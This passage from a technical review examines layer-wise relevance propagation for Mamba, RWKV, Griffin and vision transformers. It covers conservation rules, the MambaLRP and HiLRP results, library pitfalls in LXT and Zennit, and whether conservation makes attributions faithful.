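This removes $\varepsilon_t$. Adding the equation for every step, including a last one that only reads the memory, then cancels all the intermediate memory terms. The initial state is zero and holds no relevance, so

$$\sum_t R(x_t) = \sum_t R(y_t) .$$

For a given input, the repair makes the selective recurrence behave like an ordinary state-space layer whose coefficients differ from step to step. In code, it detaches three tensors before the recurrence runs.

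In the example, the repaired rule gives 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2 to $x_1$ and 1 × 1 = 1 to $x_2$. These scores sum to the output and match the leave-one-out scores. The match with leave-one-out depends on the example, because only $B_t$ varies with the input and each $B_t$ multiplies the token it is computed from.

For a single memory entry, the corresponding LRP-0 rule divides relevance between the new input and the old memory:

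$$R(x_t) = \frac{B_t x_t}{A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t}\, R(h_t) , \qquad R(h_{t-1}) = \frac{A_t h_{t-1}}{A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t}\, R(h_t) + R(y_{t-1}) .$$

Each update adds the new input to the old memory, like a skip connection, so large relevance scores of opposite sign can arise here too when the two nearly cancel.

### The constants in a Mamba model

Constants that are part of a coefficient get no relevance under this rule, while constants added to the signal get a share.

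| Constant | Where it enters | Relevance it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix $A$ | Inside $A_t$ | None |
| Bias $b_\Delta$ | Inside $\Delta_t$, and so inside $A_t$ and $B_t$ | None |
| Convolution bias | Added to the signal before the SiLU | A share |
| Biases of linear layers on the signal path, if any | Added to the signal | A share |
| Initial state $h_0$ | First step of the recurrence | None, because it is zero |
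| Direct weight $D$ | Multiplies $x_t$ on a path around the recurrence | None, because it is a weight |

The constants that receive no share of the relevance can still influence the output. Suppose an entry of $A$ is −1 and a token contributes nothing to $z_t$. The memory then keeps 98% of its value when $b_\Delta = -4$, but only 50% when $b_\Delta = 0$. This change in $b_\Delta$ can almost halve the output, but the repaired rule conserves relevance exactly in both cases.

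A convolution bias, by contrast, causes a conservation residual, and the options for handling its share are the same as for any other bias.

By default, the reference implementation of Mamba has biases in the convolution and in the projection that produces $\Delta_t$, but not in the block's other linear layers. The released language models use these defaults, so only the convolution biases should absorb relevance inside their blocks, although a classification layer added later may have its own bias. Image versions of Mamba also add a learned class token to the sequence of image patches. Any relevance that reaches this token's starting vector cannot be assigned to a pixel.

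The direct weight $D$ is missing from the equations above, but the reference implementation includes it:

$$y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t .$$

The second term is a skip connection with a learned weight and no bias, so it conserves relevance. With $D = 1$ in the example, the output rises from 3 to 4, and the score of $x_2$ rises from 1 to 2.

The initial state matters when a program processes a long text in pieces. If the program saves the state after the first token and explains the output from the second token alone, the example starts from a stored state of 4. The output is still 3, but $x_2$ receives a relevance of only 1. The other 2 belong to the stored state, and the program has to trace them back to the first token or report them separately.

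### A token that erases the memory

Constant coefficients hide any effect that a token has only through those coefficients. Suppose the memory is $h_1 = 4$ when a second token arrives, with

$$A_2 = \sigma(-4 x_2) , \qquad B_2 = 0 , \qquad C_2 = 1 .$$

Mamba computes this $A_2$ when the entry of $A$ is −1 and the value inside the softplus is $4x_2$. At $x_2 = 1$, the second token erases almost all of the memory and the output is 0.07, whereas the output would be 2 at $x_2 = 0$.

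| Method | $h_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant coefficients | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.07 | −0.28 | −0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.67 | −0.60 | 0.07 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.07 | −1.93 | −1.86 |

The repaired rule conserves relevance but assigns none to the token that reduced the output by 96%. Gradient×Input gives this token a score with the correct sign, but the score is too small because the sigmoid is almost flat at this point. With Integrated Gradients, the attributions sum to the output and the token still gets a negative score, but the method needs a baseline and many gradient evaluations.

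A token that retrieves information can also receive no relevance. If the memory is 4, $A_2 = 1$, $B_2 = 0$ and $C_2 = x_2 = 1$, the output is 4, but it would be 0 without the second token. The repaired rule still gives all the relevance to the memory. CP-LRP has the same problem when a query determines which token an attention head attends to.

Holding $B_t$ constant does less harm, because $B_t$ and $x_t$ come from the same position. Splitting their product differently would mostly move relevance among that position's channels rather than between tokens.

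These examples cover only a single recurrence. In a complete Mamba block, a token that retrieves information also controls the gate at its position, and the half rule gives that gate half of the relevance. This may be one reason the half rule outperformed a constant gate in Mamba. An erasing token earlier in the sequence can't receive relevance from a later output this way within the same layer, because its gate affects only its own position. It can still receive relevance if later layers use information carried forward by its skip connection.

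### The MambaLRP experiments

MambaLRP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, combines constant coefficients with the identity rule for the SiLU, the half rule for the gate and a constant denominator in RMSNorm. They fine-tuned language models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on four classification tasks: film reviews (SST-2), short biographies of people in five medical occupations (Medical BIOS), pairs of sentences that may contradict each other (SNLI), and emotions in tweets. The models classified 89% to 94% of the validation examples correctly. For images, they used Vim-S, a vision version of Mamba trained on ImageNet.

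Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked conservation by plotting each output against the sum of its input scores, for the smallest language model on film reviews and for Vim-S. With Gradient×Input, the output and the sum often differed greatly. With MambaLRP, most points lay close to the line of equality, and they attribute the remaining gap to biases in linear and convolution layers. This explanation fits the equations, but they did not measure how much the biases contribute or report the average gap.

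Faithfulness was measured by replacing a growing share of the input with zeros, in steps of 10%, and recording the score of the predicted class. The table gives $\Delta A^F$ (higher is better) for the smallest language model and Vim-S. "LRP with LN-rule" uses LRP-0 and a constant normalization denominator, but none of the three other rules. Attention Rollout and Mamba-Attribution treat the recurrence as a form of attention.

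| Method | Film reviews | Biographies | SNLI | Emotions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.012 | 0.044 | 0.010 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.078 | 0.200 | −0.039 | −0.787 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.377 | 1.661 | 0.486 | 1.808 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.857 | 1.296 | 0.453 | 1.808 | 1.217 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.657 | 2.228 | 0.242 | 0.389 | 2.427 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 1.190 | 3.126 | 0.513 | 2.003 | 2.676 |
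| LRP with LN-rule | 0.877 | 2.217 | 0.673 | 3.079 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.978 | 3.906 | 0.989 | 3.523 | 4.715 |

The next table gives the results for the largest language model.

| Method | Film reviews | Biographies | SNLI | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | −0.043 | −1.434 | 0.083 | −1.533 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.675 | −1.908 | −0.747 | −4.228 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 0.331 | 4.314 |
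| Attention Rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 0.292 | 0.530 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.341 | 5.326 | 0.343 | 3.849 |
| LRP with LN-rule | 0.820 | 5.305 | 0.731 | 5.094 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 0.899 | 5.637 |

MambaLRP scored best in all 13 comparisons. Its lead over LRP with only the LN-rule ranged from 4% (emotions, 1.4 billion parameters) to 126% (film reviews, 130 million parameters). SmoothGrad did well on the smallest model but scored worse than random on both larger ones. The values are differences in class scores, so they can be compared between methods on the same model and dataset but not between models.

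Some of MambaLRP's lead over the attention-based methods may come from the measure. Attention Rollout and Mamba-Attribution give no negative scores, so they cannot rank a word that opposes the predicted class below an irrelevant one. MambaLRP can. Removing opposing words first keeps the class score high, which raises $\Delta A^F$. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also wrote their own versions of both attention-based methods for the language models because no code was available.

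### Which rules matter most

The ablations remove one rule at a time from MambaLRP, on the smallest language model and Vim-S.

| Rules in use | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without constant coefficients | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Keeping the coefficients constant matters far more than the other two rules. Without this rule, the score falls by 71% on film reviews and 97% on ImageNet, compared with about 2% without the SiLU rule. One likely reason is that Gradient×Input gives tokens extra relevance for being read while important information was in memory, which affects tokens throughout the sequence.

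The version without constant coefficients unexpectedly scores lower than LRP with only the LN-rule in the first table, even though the latter also lacks the SiLU and gate rules. The scores are 0.577 and 0.877 on film reviews, and 0.144 and 2.548 on ImageNet. Unless the two implementations differ in other ways, repairing the SiLU and the gate but not the recurrence makes the attribution less faithful. The benefit of a conserving rule can therefore depend on which other components conserve relevance.

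On Vim-S, MambaLRP also uses LRP-γ in the convolutions, with γ = 0.25. This choice hardly affects the result, since LRP-0 everywhere scores 4.684 and LRP-γ in all the block's linear and convolution layers scores 4.196. But for attention-based image classifiers, LRP-γ accounted for most of the improvement over Gradient×Input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues saw no clear benefit from LRP-γ in their language models.

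MambaLRP is also fast because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. The table gives the average time in seconds to explain one biography with the smallest language model. Fast kernels are optimized GPU routines for the recurrence.

| Method | Without fast kernels | With fast kernels |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.435 | 0.031 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.756 | 0.034 |
| Attention Rollout | 2.156 | not reported |
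| Mamba-Attribution | 2.666 | not reported |
| Integrated Gradients | 22.807 | 0.974 |
| SmoothGrad | 22.977 | 0.979 |

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad each used 30 samples. MambaLRP probably beats Gradient×Input because it skips the gradients of the coefficients.

### Long contexts and other uses

In theory, a fixed-size memory can carry information over thousands of tokens, but a model may not learn to use it over such distances. To test this, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues gave the smallest pretrained model 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens and had it generate ten more tokens for each. They recorded the positions of the ten tokens most relevant to each prediction. Most were near the end of the context, but some were spread throughout it. In one case with 5,775 tokens of context, the model predicted 1972 as the year an album came out, and MambaLRP highlighted earlier dates as evidence for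 the prediction.

They also applied LRP with constant attention weights to Llama 2 and Llama 3. Llama 3 relied more than Mamba on tokens at medium distances. Llama 2's relevant tokens were spread more evenly across the text, but many were only formatting, and its output became nonsensical beyond its training context length of 4,096 tokens. Relevance on distant tokens is therefore not enough to show that a model uses long-range information well. The Llama 3 model was also about 60 times larger than the Mamba model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

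Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also hid a passkey in 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of repetitive filler text and asked a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters to retrieve it. They checked whether the passkey's location was among the two most relevant tokens. They chose two because the token just before the prediction was usually the most relevant. In one example, the passkey was 6300, but the text also contained the instruction "Pass the key to room 6300". The model gave the right answer, which an ordinary accuracy test would count as a success, but MambaLRP assigned the relevance to the room number. The researchers do not report removing the room number, which would have shown whether the model depended on it.

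They also looked for gendered words among the five most relevant tokens when a model classified someone as a nurse. The frequency was 0.058 for the smallest Mamba model and 0.042 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. An earlier study found 0.24 for GPT-2, 0.11 for T5 and 0.06 for RoBERTa, so the smallest Mamba model and RoBERTa are almost the same. Because the analysis treats the coefficients as constant, it could also miss a gendered word that affected the prediction only by changing what the model kept in memory.

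### The recurrence as hidden attention

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, take a different approach. Substituting the recurrence into itself until only inputs remain gives

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j , \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i \Big( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k \Big) B_j .$$

Like attention weights, the matrix entries $\alpha_{ij}$ measure how strongly output $i$ depends on input $j$. $C_i$ corresponds to a query, $B_j$ to a key and $x_j$ to a value. The product of the $A_k$ has no counterpart in ordinary attention and describes how much of the memory is retained between the two positions. Because there is no softmax, the weights can be negative and need not sum to 1.

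For a single recurrence, hidden attention and the repaired LRP rule decompose the output in the same way. The term $\alpha_{ij} x_j$ is exactly the relevance that input $j$ receives when the output is $y_i$. In the first numerical example, the last row of the attention matrix is (1, 1), and multiplying it elementwise by the inputs (2, 1) gives scores of 2 and 1, whereas the attention weights alone would give the two inputs equal scores.

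The approaches differ in how they combine channels and layers. Each channel has its own matrix, so there are far too many to inspect. *LaTIM* (2025) gives the example of a 370-million-parameter model with 48 layers of 1,024 channels, and therefore about 49,000 matrices for every input. Mamba-2 has fewer because its channels share heads, but *LaTIM* notes that it still lacks a single map for a layer or the whole model.

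Ali, Zimerman and Wolf average the matrices over the channels of each layer. Their version of Attention Rollout adds the identity matrix for the skip connection and multiplies the results across layers, which gives the same map for every class. Their second method, Mamba-Attribution, gives a class-specific map. It multiplies the averaged matrix by the averaged gradient of the block's output and keeps only the positive entries before adding the identity.

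Neither method divides the output score among the inputs. Averaging can cancel positive and negative weights from different channels, and the final maps leave out the values $x_j$. The maps can still rank image regions usefully, but their sums do not measure whether relevance is conserved.

### Extending hidden attention to the whole block

The original hidden attention covers only the recurrence. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, add the convolution, the SiLU and the gate. Apart from the linear projections, which do not mix tokens, and any biases, which they ignore, they write the block as

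$$y = G\, \alpha\, S\, M\, x .$$

The matrix $M$ applies the convolution, $S$ contains the sigmoid factors of the SiLU, and $G$ contains the gate values. Treating these matrices as constants gives the identity rule for the SiLU and signal-take-all for the gate. Within a block, this decomposition differs from MambaLRP mainly at the gate, where MambaLRP uses the half rule.

They compared the two versions on a small vision Mamba model by removing image patches in order of relevance and measuring the area under the accuracy curve, in percent. Lower is better when the most relevant patches are removed first, and higher is better when the least relevant are removed first.

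| Method | Most relevant first: recurrence only | Whole block | Least relevant first: recurrence only | Whole block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 17.268 | 13.264 | 34.025 | 47.705 |
| Attention Rollout | 18.806 | 12.830 | 41.864 | 50.035 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 16.619 | 11.350 | 39.632 | 51.310 |

Including the whole block improved every result. It also helped in tests on language models, but by less. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model on a set of science questions, the insertion score rose from 0.918 to 0.939 (higher is better) and the pruning error fell from 1.239 to 1.082 (lower is better).

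Wolf and colleagues also measured how well the maps matched hand-drawn outlines of objects. The overlap was 62.51% for the full version, 62.41% without the SiLU factors, 55.78% without the gate, 50.64% without the convolution and 53.19% with only the recurrence. The small effect of the SiLU agrees with the MambaLRP ablation, although that ablation changed a propagation rule rather than removing a factor from the map.

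Another experiment used attributions to improve prompts for language models. On the Snarks sarcasm task, the accuracy of a 1.3-billion-parameter model rose from 44.54% to 53.11% with the original hidden attention and to 56.15% with the whole-block version. Most of the gain therefore came from using an attribution at all. On a commonsense test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the two versions were nearly equal, at 56.10% and 56.08%.

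Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared MambaLRP only with the original hidden attention, so their results do not show whether it is better than the whole-block version. The published scores cannot be compared directly, because one group measured accuracy and the other measured the score of the predicted class. Running both methods on the same model, and also testing MambaLRP with a constant gate, would separate the effect of the gate rule from the effect of averaging over channels.

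### Mamba-2, Griffin, RWKV and hybrid models

Other recent recurrent models need a similar repair. *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Selective State-Space Models* (Muca Cirone, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) describes selectivity as a multiplicative interaction between the input and the memory, and identifies it in Griffin, GLA and HGRN2 as well as Mamba. This product is not homogeneous of degree 1, so Gradient×Input generally does not conserve relevance in any of these models.

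The equations that Wolf and colleagues give for three other architectures show what to hold constant:

- Mamba-2 adds a normalization layer after the gate. Its denominator has to be constant, as in RMSNorm.
- Griffin updates its memory by $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + \sqrt{1 - a_t^2}\; i_t x_t$, where the decay $a_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ both come from sigmoids with biases. Holding $a_t$ and $i_t$ constant makes the update linear, and their biases then get no relevance.
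- RWKV takes a weighted average of earlier values. The weights depend on learned keys and on distance, and they sum to 1. Holding them constant is the same repair as CP-LRP.

Griffin's output gate uses a GELU, which is 0 at zero input, while RWKV's uses a sigmoid, which is 0.5 there. If the value at zero input explains why the half rule worked for Mamba and signal-take-all for LSTMs, the half rule should suit Griffin and signal-take-all should suit RWKV. This prediction is based only on the formulas, but it would be easy to test with the deletion measures used for Mamba.

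Hybrid models, which combine attention layers with recurrent ones, need no additional rule. Relevance is conserved in each layer separately, so an implementation can hold the attention weights constant in one layer and the recurrence coefficients constant in the next. But no relevance passes through values held constant, so a token that acts only by directing attention or erasing memory would receive none.

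## Checking conservation in a working model

A rule that conserves relevance in theory can still fail in code if the program skips it or applies it to the wrong layer. The basic check runs Gradient×Input with the repairs in place, using one forward and one backward pass, and compares the sum of the input scores with the output. But a small residual can be the sum of several errors, so the check also has to trace the residual to its sources.

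### Choosing the output score

The simplest score to explain is a logit, the value for a class or token before the final softmax, because a probability adds another nonlinear step. With two logits of 2 and 1, the first class has a probability of 0.731, but the Gradient×Input scores of the two logits for that probability sum to 0.197. A network that conserved relevance perfectly up to its logits would therefore seem to lose 73% of it.

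Logits have a different problem, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. GPT-2's logits are mostly negative, and the *Quickstart* guide for LXT, the software library that accompanies AttnLRP, warns that this can reverse the signs of a heatmap. It suggests starting the backward pass with 1 at the chosen logit and −1/N at each of the others, where N is the number of possible tokens. The input scores should then sum to roughly the chosen logit minus the average logit, not to the logit itself.

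The correct total also depends on the starting value, which the scores sum to if no relevance is lost. In LXT's older "explicit" version, the example in *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* starts from the logit, while the one in *On-the-fly Modifications* starts from 1.

### The procedure

The pseudocode below uses the rewrites that Ernst and colleagues give for activation functions, gated products and RMSNorm, together with CP-LRP's constant attention weights.

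```
# Same forward values, different gradients
activation(a)    = a * detach(g(a) / a)
gated_product(p) = 0.5 * p + 0.5 * detach(p)
rms_norm(a)      = a / detach(rms(a))
attention(P, V)  = detach(P) @ V

score = model(x)[chosen_class]
backward(score)

input_sum  = sum(x * grad(x))
bias_share = sum(b * grad(b) for every bias b)
residual   = score - input_sum
rule_error = residual - bias_share
```

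Here the biases include every constant added to the signal, such as normalization shifts and learned position vectors. If all the rules conserve relevance, the rule error is zero up to rounding. AttnLRP is an exception. The hidden bias in its softmax rule is not a model parameter, so that bias's share of the relevance is counted as rule error.

The gradient form has no stabilizer in the linear layers. A program that applies LRP-ε explicitly must also subtract the stabilizer's share.

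The modified model should also give the same output as the original. In LXT, for instance, the example for RMSNorm subtracts the mean, which RMSNorm does not do, so anyone who copied it into an RMSNorm model would be explaining a different network.

### A block in which errors cancel

The following block has a skip connection, a product and a bias:

$$y = x + (x + 1)(0.5x) .$$

At $x = 2$, the skip connection contributes 2 and the product contributes 3, so the output is 5. The gradient is 3.5, so plain Gradient×Input gives 7, which is 2 more than the output. It counts the product twice, which adds 3, and leaves the bias's share out of the input's relevance, which subtracts 1.

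With the half rule, each factor of the product receives 1.5. The factor $0.5x$ passes all of its share to the input, while $x + 1$ passes 1 to the input and 0.5 to the bias. The skip connection adds 2, so the input receives 4.5 in total.

The doubling error is 3, but the excess is only 2 because the bias offsets part of the error. Adding a bias of 2 to the second factor removes the excess entirely, although the doubling error remains. The block is then $y = x + (x + 1)(0.5x + 2)$, and its output at $x = 2$ is 11.

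| Second factor | Rule | Input score | Bias share | Residual | Rule error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5x$ | Gradient×Input | 7 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| $0.5x$ | Half rule | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $0.5x + 2$ | Gradient×Input | 11 | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| $0.5x + 2$ | Half rule | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

In the second block, plain Gradient×Input has no residual even though it doubles the relevance of the product. The half rule leaves a residual of 41% of the output, all of which is the biases' share of the relevance. The total relevance can therefore be close to the output even when some layers do not conserve it, and a large residual does not mean that a rule is wrong.

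Another way to separate the two is to set every bias to zero in a copy of the model. The copy computes a different function, but conserving rules must still leave no residual. Without its bias, the first block outputs 4. The half rule assigns the input a relevance of 4, while plain Gradient×Input assigns it 6.

### Tracing the residual through the layers

Errors can also cancel between layers, so the same calculation should be repeated for each block. The total relevance at a block's boundary is the sum of each activation there multiplied by its gradient. The block's rule error is the difference between the totals at its output and input, minus its bias shares. The boundary must include everything that passes between the blocks, because a measurement inside a branch would miss the relevance on the skip connection.

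*HiLRP* records these totals at each stage of a network and divides them by the explained score. *LibraGrad*, another method for vision transformers, reports a Completeness Error, which compares the attributions with the model's output. Either number is more informative when reported with the bias shares.

Rounding errors can be mistaken for errors in the propagation rules. LXT's *Quickstart* loads Llama in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits, and switches to higher precision only for the final sum. A conservation check should use higher precision throughout, especially if large positive and negative scores nearly cancel.

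### Failures that raise no error

If a normalization layer runs without its rule, the relevance it passes down sums to zero, because rescaling the layer's input does not change its output. *HiLRP* found that this can easily happen with timm, a widely used library of image models. Some of timm's normalization layers are subclasses with their own forward function, so modifying the parent class does not affect them. The program still runs and produces a heatmap. If the affected layer is the last normalization before the classifier, which no skip connection bypasses, the total stays at zero in all earlier layers, apart from bias shares. *HiLRP* therefore modifies each class separately and stops with an error if a normalization layer runs without its rule.

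Fused attention kernels can cause a similar failure. They compute the logits, the softmax and the weighted sum in one call, so a modified softmax elsewhere in the code never runs. LXT avoids this by applying the half rule outside the kernel, to the queries and keys before the call and to the output after it. For CP-LRP, detaching the queries and keys before the call has the same effect as detaching the attention weights. The gradient of the query projection's weights should then be exactly zero, and a nonzero value means the program bypassed the rule.

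The conservation check has to use the raw scores, because post-processing can change their sum even after a correct backward pass. LXT's examples divide the scores by the largest absolute score before plotting, so scores of 2 and 3 become 0.67 and 1. Heat quantization also changes the sum. Rescaling can hide errors too, because it makes a heatmap look normal even when the original total was wrong.

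Julia-XAI's *Supporting New Layers and Activation Functions* describes an LRP package that raises an error when it finds an unknown layer or activation function, unless the user turns the checks off. This catches missing rules but not incorrect ones.

### Additions and biases in Zennit and LXT

A skip connection needs its own rule when the program sends relevance itself backward through PyTorch's gradient system, as Zennit and the explicit version of LXT do. Without that rule, PyTorch passes the incoming value unchanged to both terms of an addition, so in the first block above, the skip connection and the product would each receive 5 instead of 2 and 3. A transformer with 32 blocks has 64 such additions. If each one doubled the total, the scores would sum to about 18 quintillion times the output.

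The explicit version of LXT requires users to replace each addition with a function called `add2`, which applies LRP-ε. LXT can make the replacements automatically by tracing the model's operations, but this does not work for every model. According to Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, most of its preset rule combinations use the Norm rule for additions, which Zennit describes as essentially LRP-ε for layers without weights. The rule applies only where the model represents the addition as a separate layer.

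LXT's newer "efficient" version sends the gradient backward and multiplies it by the input at the end. According to LXT, PyTorch's gradient is already correct for additions, so additions need no change. An ordinary addition in the model code is therefore correct in this version of the library but wrong in the older one. MambaLRP also uses modified gradients, so its skip connections need no special rule either. Users who combine Zennit's rules with the efficient version of LXT have to call a function that converts the rules to the gradient form.

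LXT and Zennit both let biases absorb relevance by default. LXT's explicit version keeps the bias in the denominator but doesn't report its share of the relevance. With LXT's efficient version, users can calculate the bias shares from the bias gradients. The *Quickstart* turns off all parameter gradients to save memory, so users have to turn them back on for the biases. Zennit has a `zero_params='bias'` option that, according to its documentation, is mostly used to ignore the bias in linear layers.

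The LRP-ε code in LXT's documentation also differs from the usual rule by adding a stabilizer of 0.000001 to every output, regardless of the output's sign. For an output of −0.000002, this halves the denominator and doubles the relevance, whereas the usual rule would absorb some of it.

LXT's developers now maintain only the efficient version. LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* lists Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers as supported, but notes that attributions for Qwen 3 are skewed toward the first token. A conservation check might miss this, because moving relevance between tokens does not change the sum. LXT's developers also warn that updates to Hugging Face's model code can break LXT's modifications, so users should repeat the check after each update.

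### Four rules for hierarchical vision transformers

*HiLRP* (September 2026) is designed for vision transformers that merge image patches from stage to stage, restrict attention to small windows or replace the softmax with a cheaper operation. It divides their operations into four types:

- Linear maps, including convolutions, use LRP-γ with γ = 0.25, or 0.05 in EfficientViT's convolutions.
- Products of two signals send all relevance through one factor. For attention, this is CP-LRP.
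- Normalization layers and gates treat the denominator or gate as constant.
- Reindexing, such as dividing an image into windows, only moves values around and needs no rule.

Merging four neighbouring patches means joining their vectors and applying a linear map, so it needs no new rule. Because conservation is local, a programmer can cover a new architecture by assigning each layer to one of the four types, although Mamba's recurrence would need a fifth rule.

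In double-precision reference code, patch merging conserved relevance to within $3 \times 10^{-16}$, and seven kinds of attention did so to within $10^{-11}$. Conservation was much less exact in pretrained models. The table compares HiLRP with a naive extension of AttnLRP that lacks the new rules. For each method, it gives the sum of the input scores divided by the logit, which is 1 when conservation is exact, and the share of 100 images in which the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object.

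| Model | Sum: naive | Sum: HiLRP | On object: naive | On object: HiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The naive maps locate the object well even when they sum to zero, so a localization test would not detect the conservation failure. HiLRP prevents the sum from collapsing to zero, but 23% to 87% of the logit is still missing from it. The paper uses the term loosely when it calls these results "conservation-valid".

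The paper attributes the gap to the use of LRP-γ in the patch embedding and the first convolutions. But LRP-γ loses relevance only to biases and the stabilizer, so the choice of γ cannot explain the loss by itself. The main text does not report the share of relevance absorbed by biases, which would show how much of the loss is rule error. In a separate ablation, CP-LRP retained 82% of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule retained only 29%. The lower figure is consistent with the hidden bias in the softmax rule.

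On the same localization test, HiLRP's scores average 0.91 over eight vision transformers, compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP. In the paper's own table, HiLRP's scores range from 0.70 to 0.98 across architectures, while those of LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the input, range from 0.80 to 0.90. The paper nevertheless claims that HiLRP has the smallest spread. The objects in these images are large and centred, and on two other localization measures, a fixed blob in the middle of the image scored better than every attribution method.

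Another test used Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an image segment over many possible orders. On 50 images, HiLRP's rank correlation with these values was 0.53 for Swin-T, 0.53 for PVT-v2 and 0.42 for EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM's was 0.52, 0.45 and 0.08, and only the difference for EfficientViT-B2 is clearly larger than the uncertainty. The test did not include AttnLRP, so it doesn't show whether better conservation improved the agreement.

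The paper also argues that Faithfulness Correlation, a common perturbation measure, cannot distinguish between methods on these models. Average scores for 118 combinations of model and method lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for individual images had a standard deviation of about 0.23. But an average over 100 images has a standard error of only about 0.02, so comparing the averages with the spread of individual scores overstates the noise.

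HiLRP also works on models that compare two inputs. On CrossViT, which passes information between two sets of image patches, it placed the highest score on the object in 98% of images. On CLIP, it highlighted the parts of an image that matched a caption, though the paper shows this only through examples. When the researchers shifted the images given to Swin-T, HiLRP's maps moved with them more consistently than gradient maps did (a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61).

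Readers can check by algebra that each rule conserves relevance. Only the paper's own tests support the relevance totals on pretrained models, the benchmark results, the agreement with Shapley values and the criticism of Faithfulness Correlation. The abstract links to a code repository, but according to the data statement, the complete code, including the conservation tests, will be available only after a journal accepts the paper.

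## Whether conservation makes an attribution faithful

A model can pass every check in the previous section and still produce useless attributions, because conservation fixes only the sum of the scores. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that is one equation with 1,000 unknowns. A method that gives each of $n$ inputs an equal share of the output, $f(x)/n$, conserves relevance exactly for every model, but it gives a comma the same score as the word that decides a film review's rating.

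A method that gives every input the same score can also satisfy local conservation. In a fully connected network, this happens when every unit divides its relevance equally among all the units in the layer below, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer.

Conservation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a faithful ranking, though it could still help in practice. It isn't necessary because doubling every score in a good attribution breaks conservation but leaves the ranking unchanged.

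### What conservation does prevent

Without conservation, a network's structure can inflate some scores relative to others. For example, Gradient×Input doubles relevance at gates, which gives more weight to paths through many gates and can change the ranking as well as the total. Conservation prevents this kind of inflation, but it limits only the total, so large scores of opposite sign can still build up, as they did in the chain of skip connections.

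Conservation also gives the scores a unit. If the scores sum to a logit, a user can add up the scores of the tokens in a sentence, compare a neuron in an early layer with one in a late layer, or keep every neuron whose score is above a fixed percentage of the total. Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the scores, so they don't measure this benefit and may understate the value of conservation.

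### Changing one rule at a time

The single-rule experiments in earlier sections gave mixed results. Constant LayerNorm denominators and constant recurrence coefficients both helped. But two conserving rules for gates, the constant gate in Mamba and the half rule in an LSTM, did worse than leaving the doubling in place. On ResNet-50, different conserving splits at the skip connections changed the score only slightly.

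Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. Their method, LTP, starts from the vector that a language model uses to compute the logit of a chosen token. It passes this vector back through the network and scores each component by the dot product of its output and the vector that reaches it. By default, LTP uses the half rule at each gate. In attention, it gives the values a weight of one half and the queries and keys a quarter each, and uses AttnLRP's softmax rule.

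They then varied the weights on the two factors of the gated feed-forward layer. The weights always sum to 1, so every setting conserves relevance equally well at the gate. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks. In the first, the method ranks attention heads and neurons by their importance for completing a sentence with the right name. In the second, it ranks the words of film reviews. The score is higher when the correct token has a high probability with only the top-ranked items present and a low probability with those items removed.

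| Share sent through the gate | Share sent through the up-projection | Heads and neurons | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 144.35 | 32.42 |
| 80% | 20% | 148.56 | 38.06 |
| 50% | 50% | 87.74 | 38.26 |
| 0% | 100% | 45.04 | 26.15 |

For heads and neurons, the best setting sends 90% of the relevance through the gate and scores 153.37, more than three times the score from sending everything through the up-projection. Conservation at the gate cannot explain any of this difference. The half rule is close to the best setting for words but far from it for heads and neurons, so the right division may depend on what the user wants to rank.

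In one comparison from the same experiment, the setting that conserved relevance better scored worse. Sending all of a head's relevance through the values, as CP-LRP does, conserves it exactly, whereas the default setting loses some in the softmax. But the default scored 87.74 on heads and neurons and 38.26 on words, while the values-only setting scored 29.14 and 28.37. AttnLRP likewise beat CP-LRP on Llama 2, but CP-LRP did at least as well in the leave-one-out study on BERT.

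Small differences between these figures mean little. Jantsch and colleagues say their results come from a single run, and they do not explain why the default setting scores 38.26 on film reviews here but 30.17 in their main comparison.

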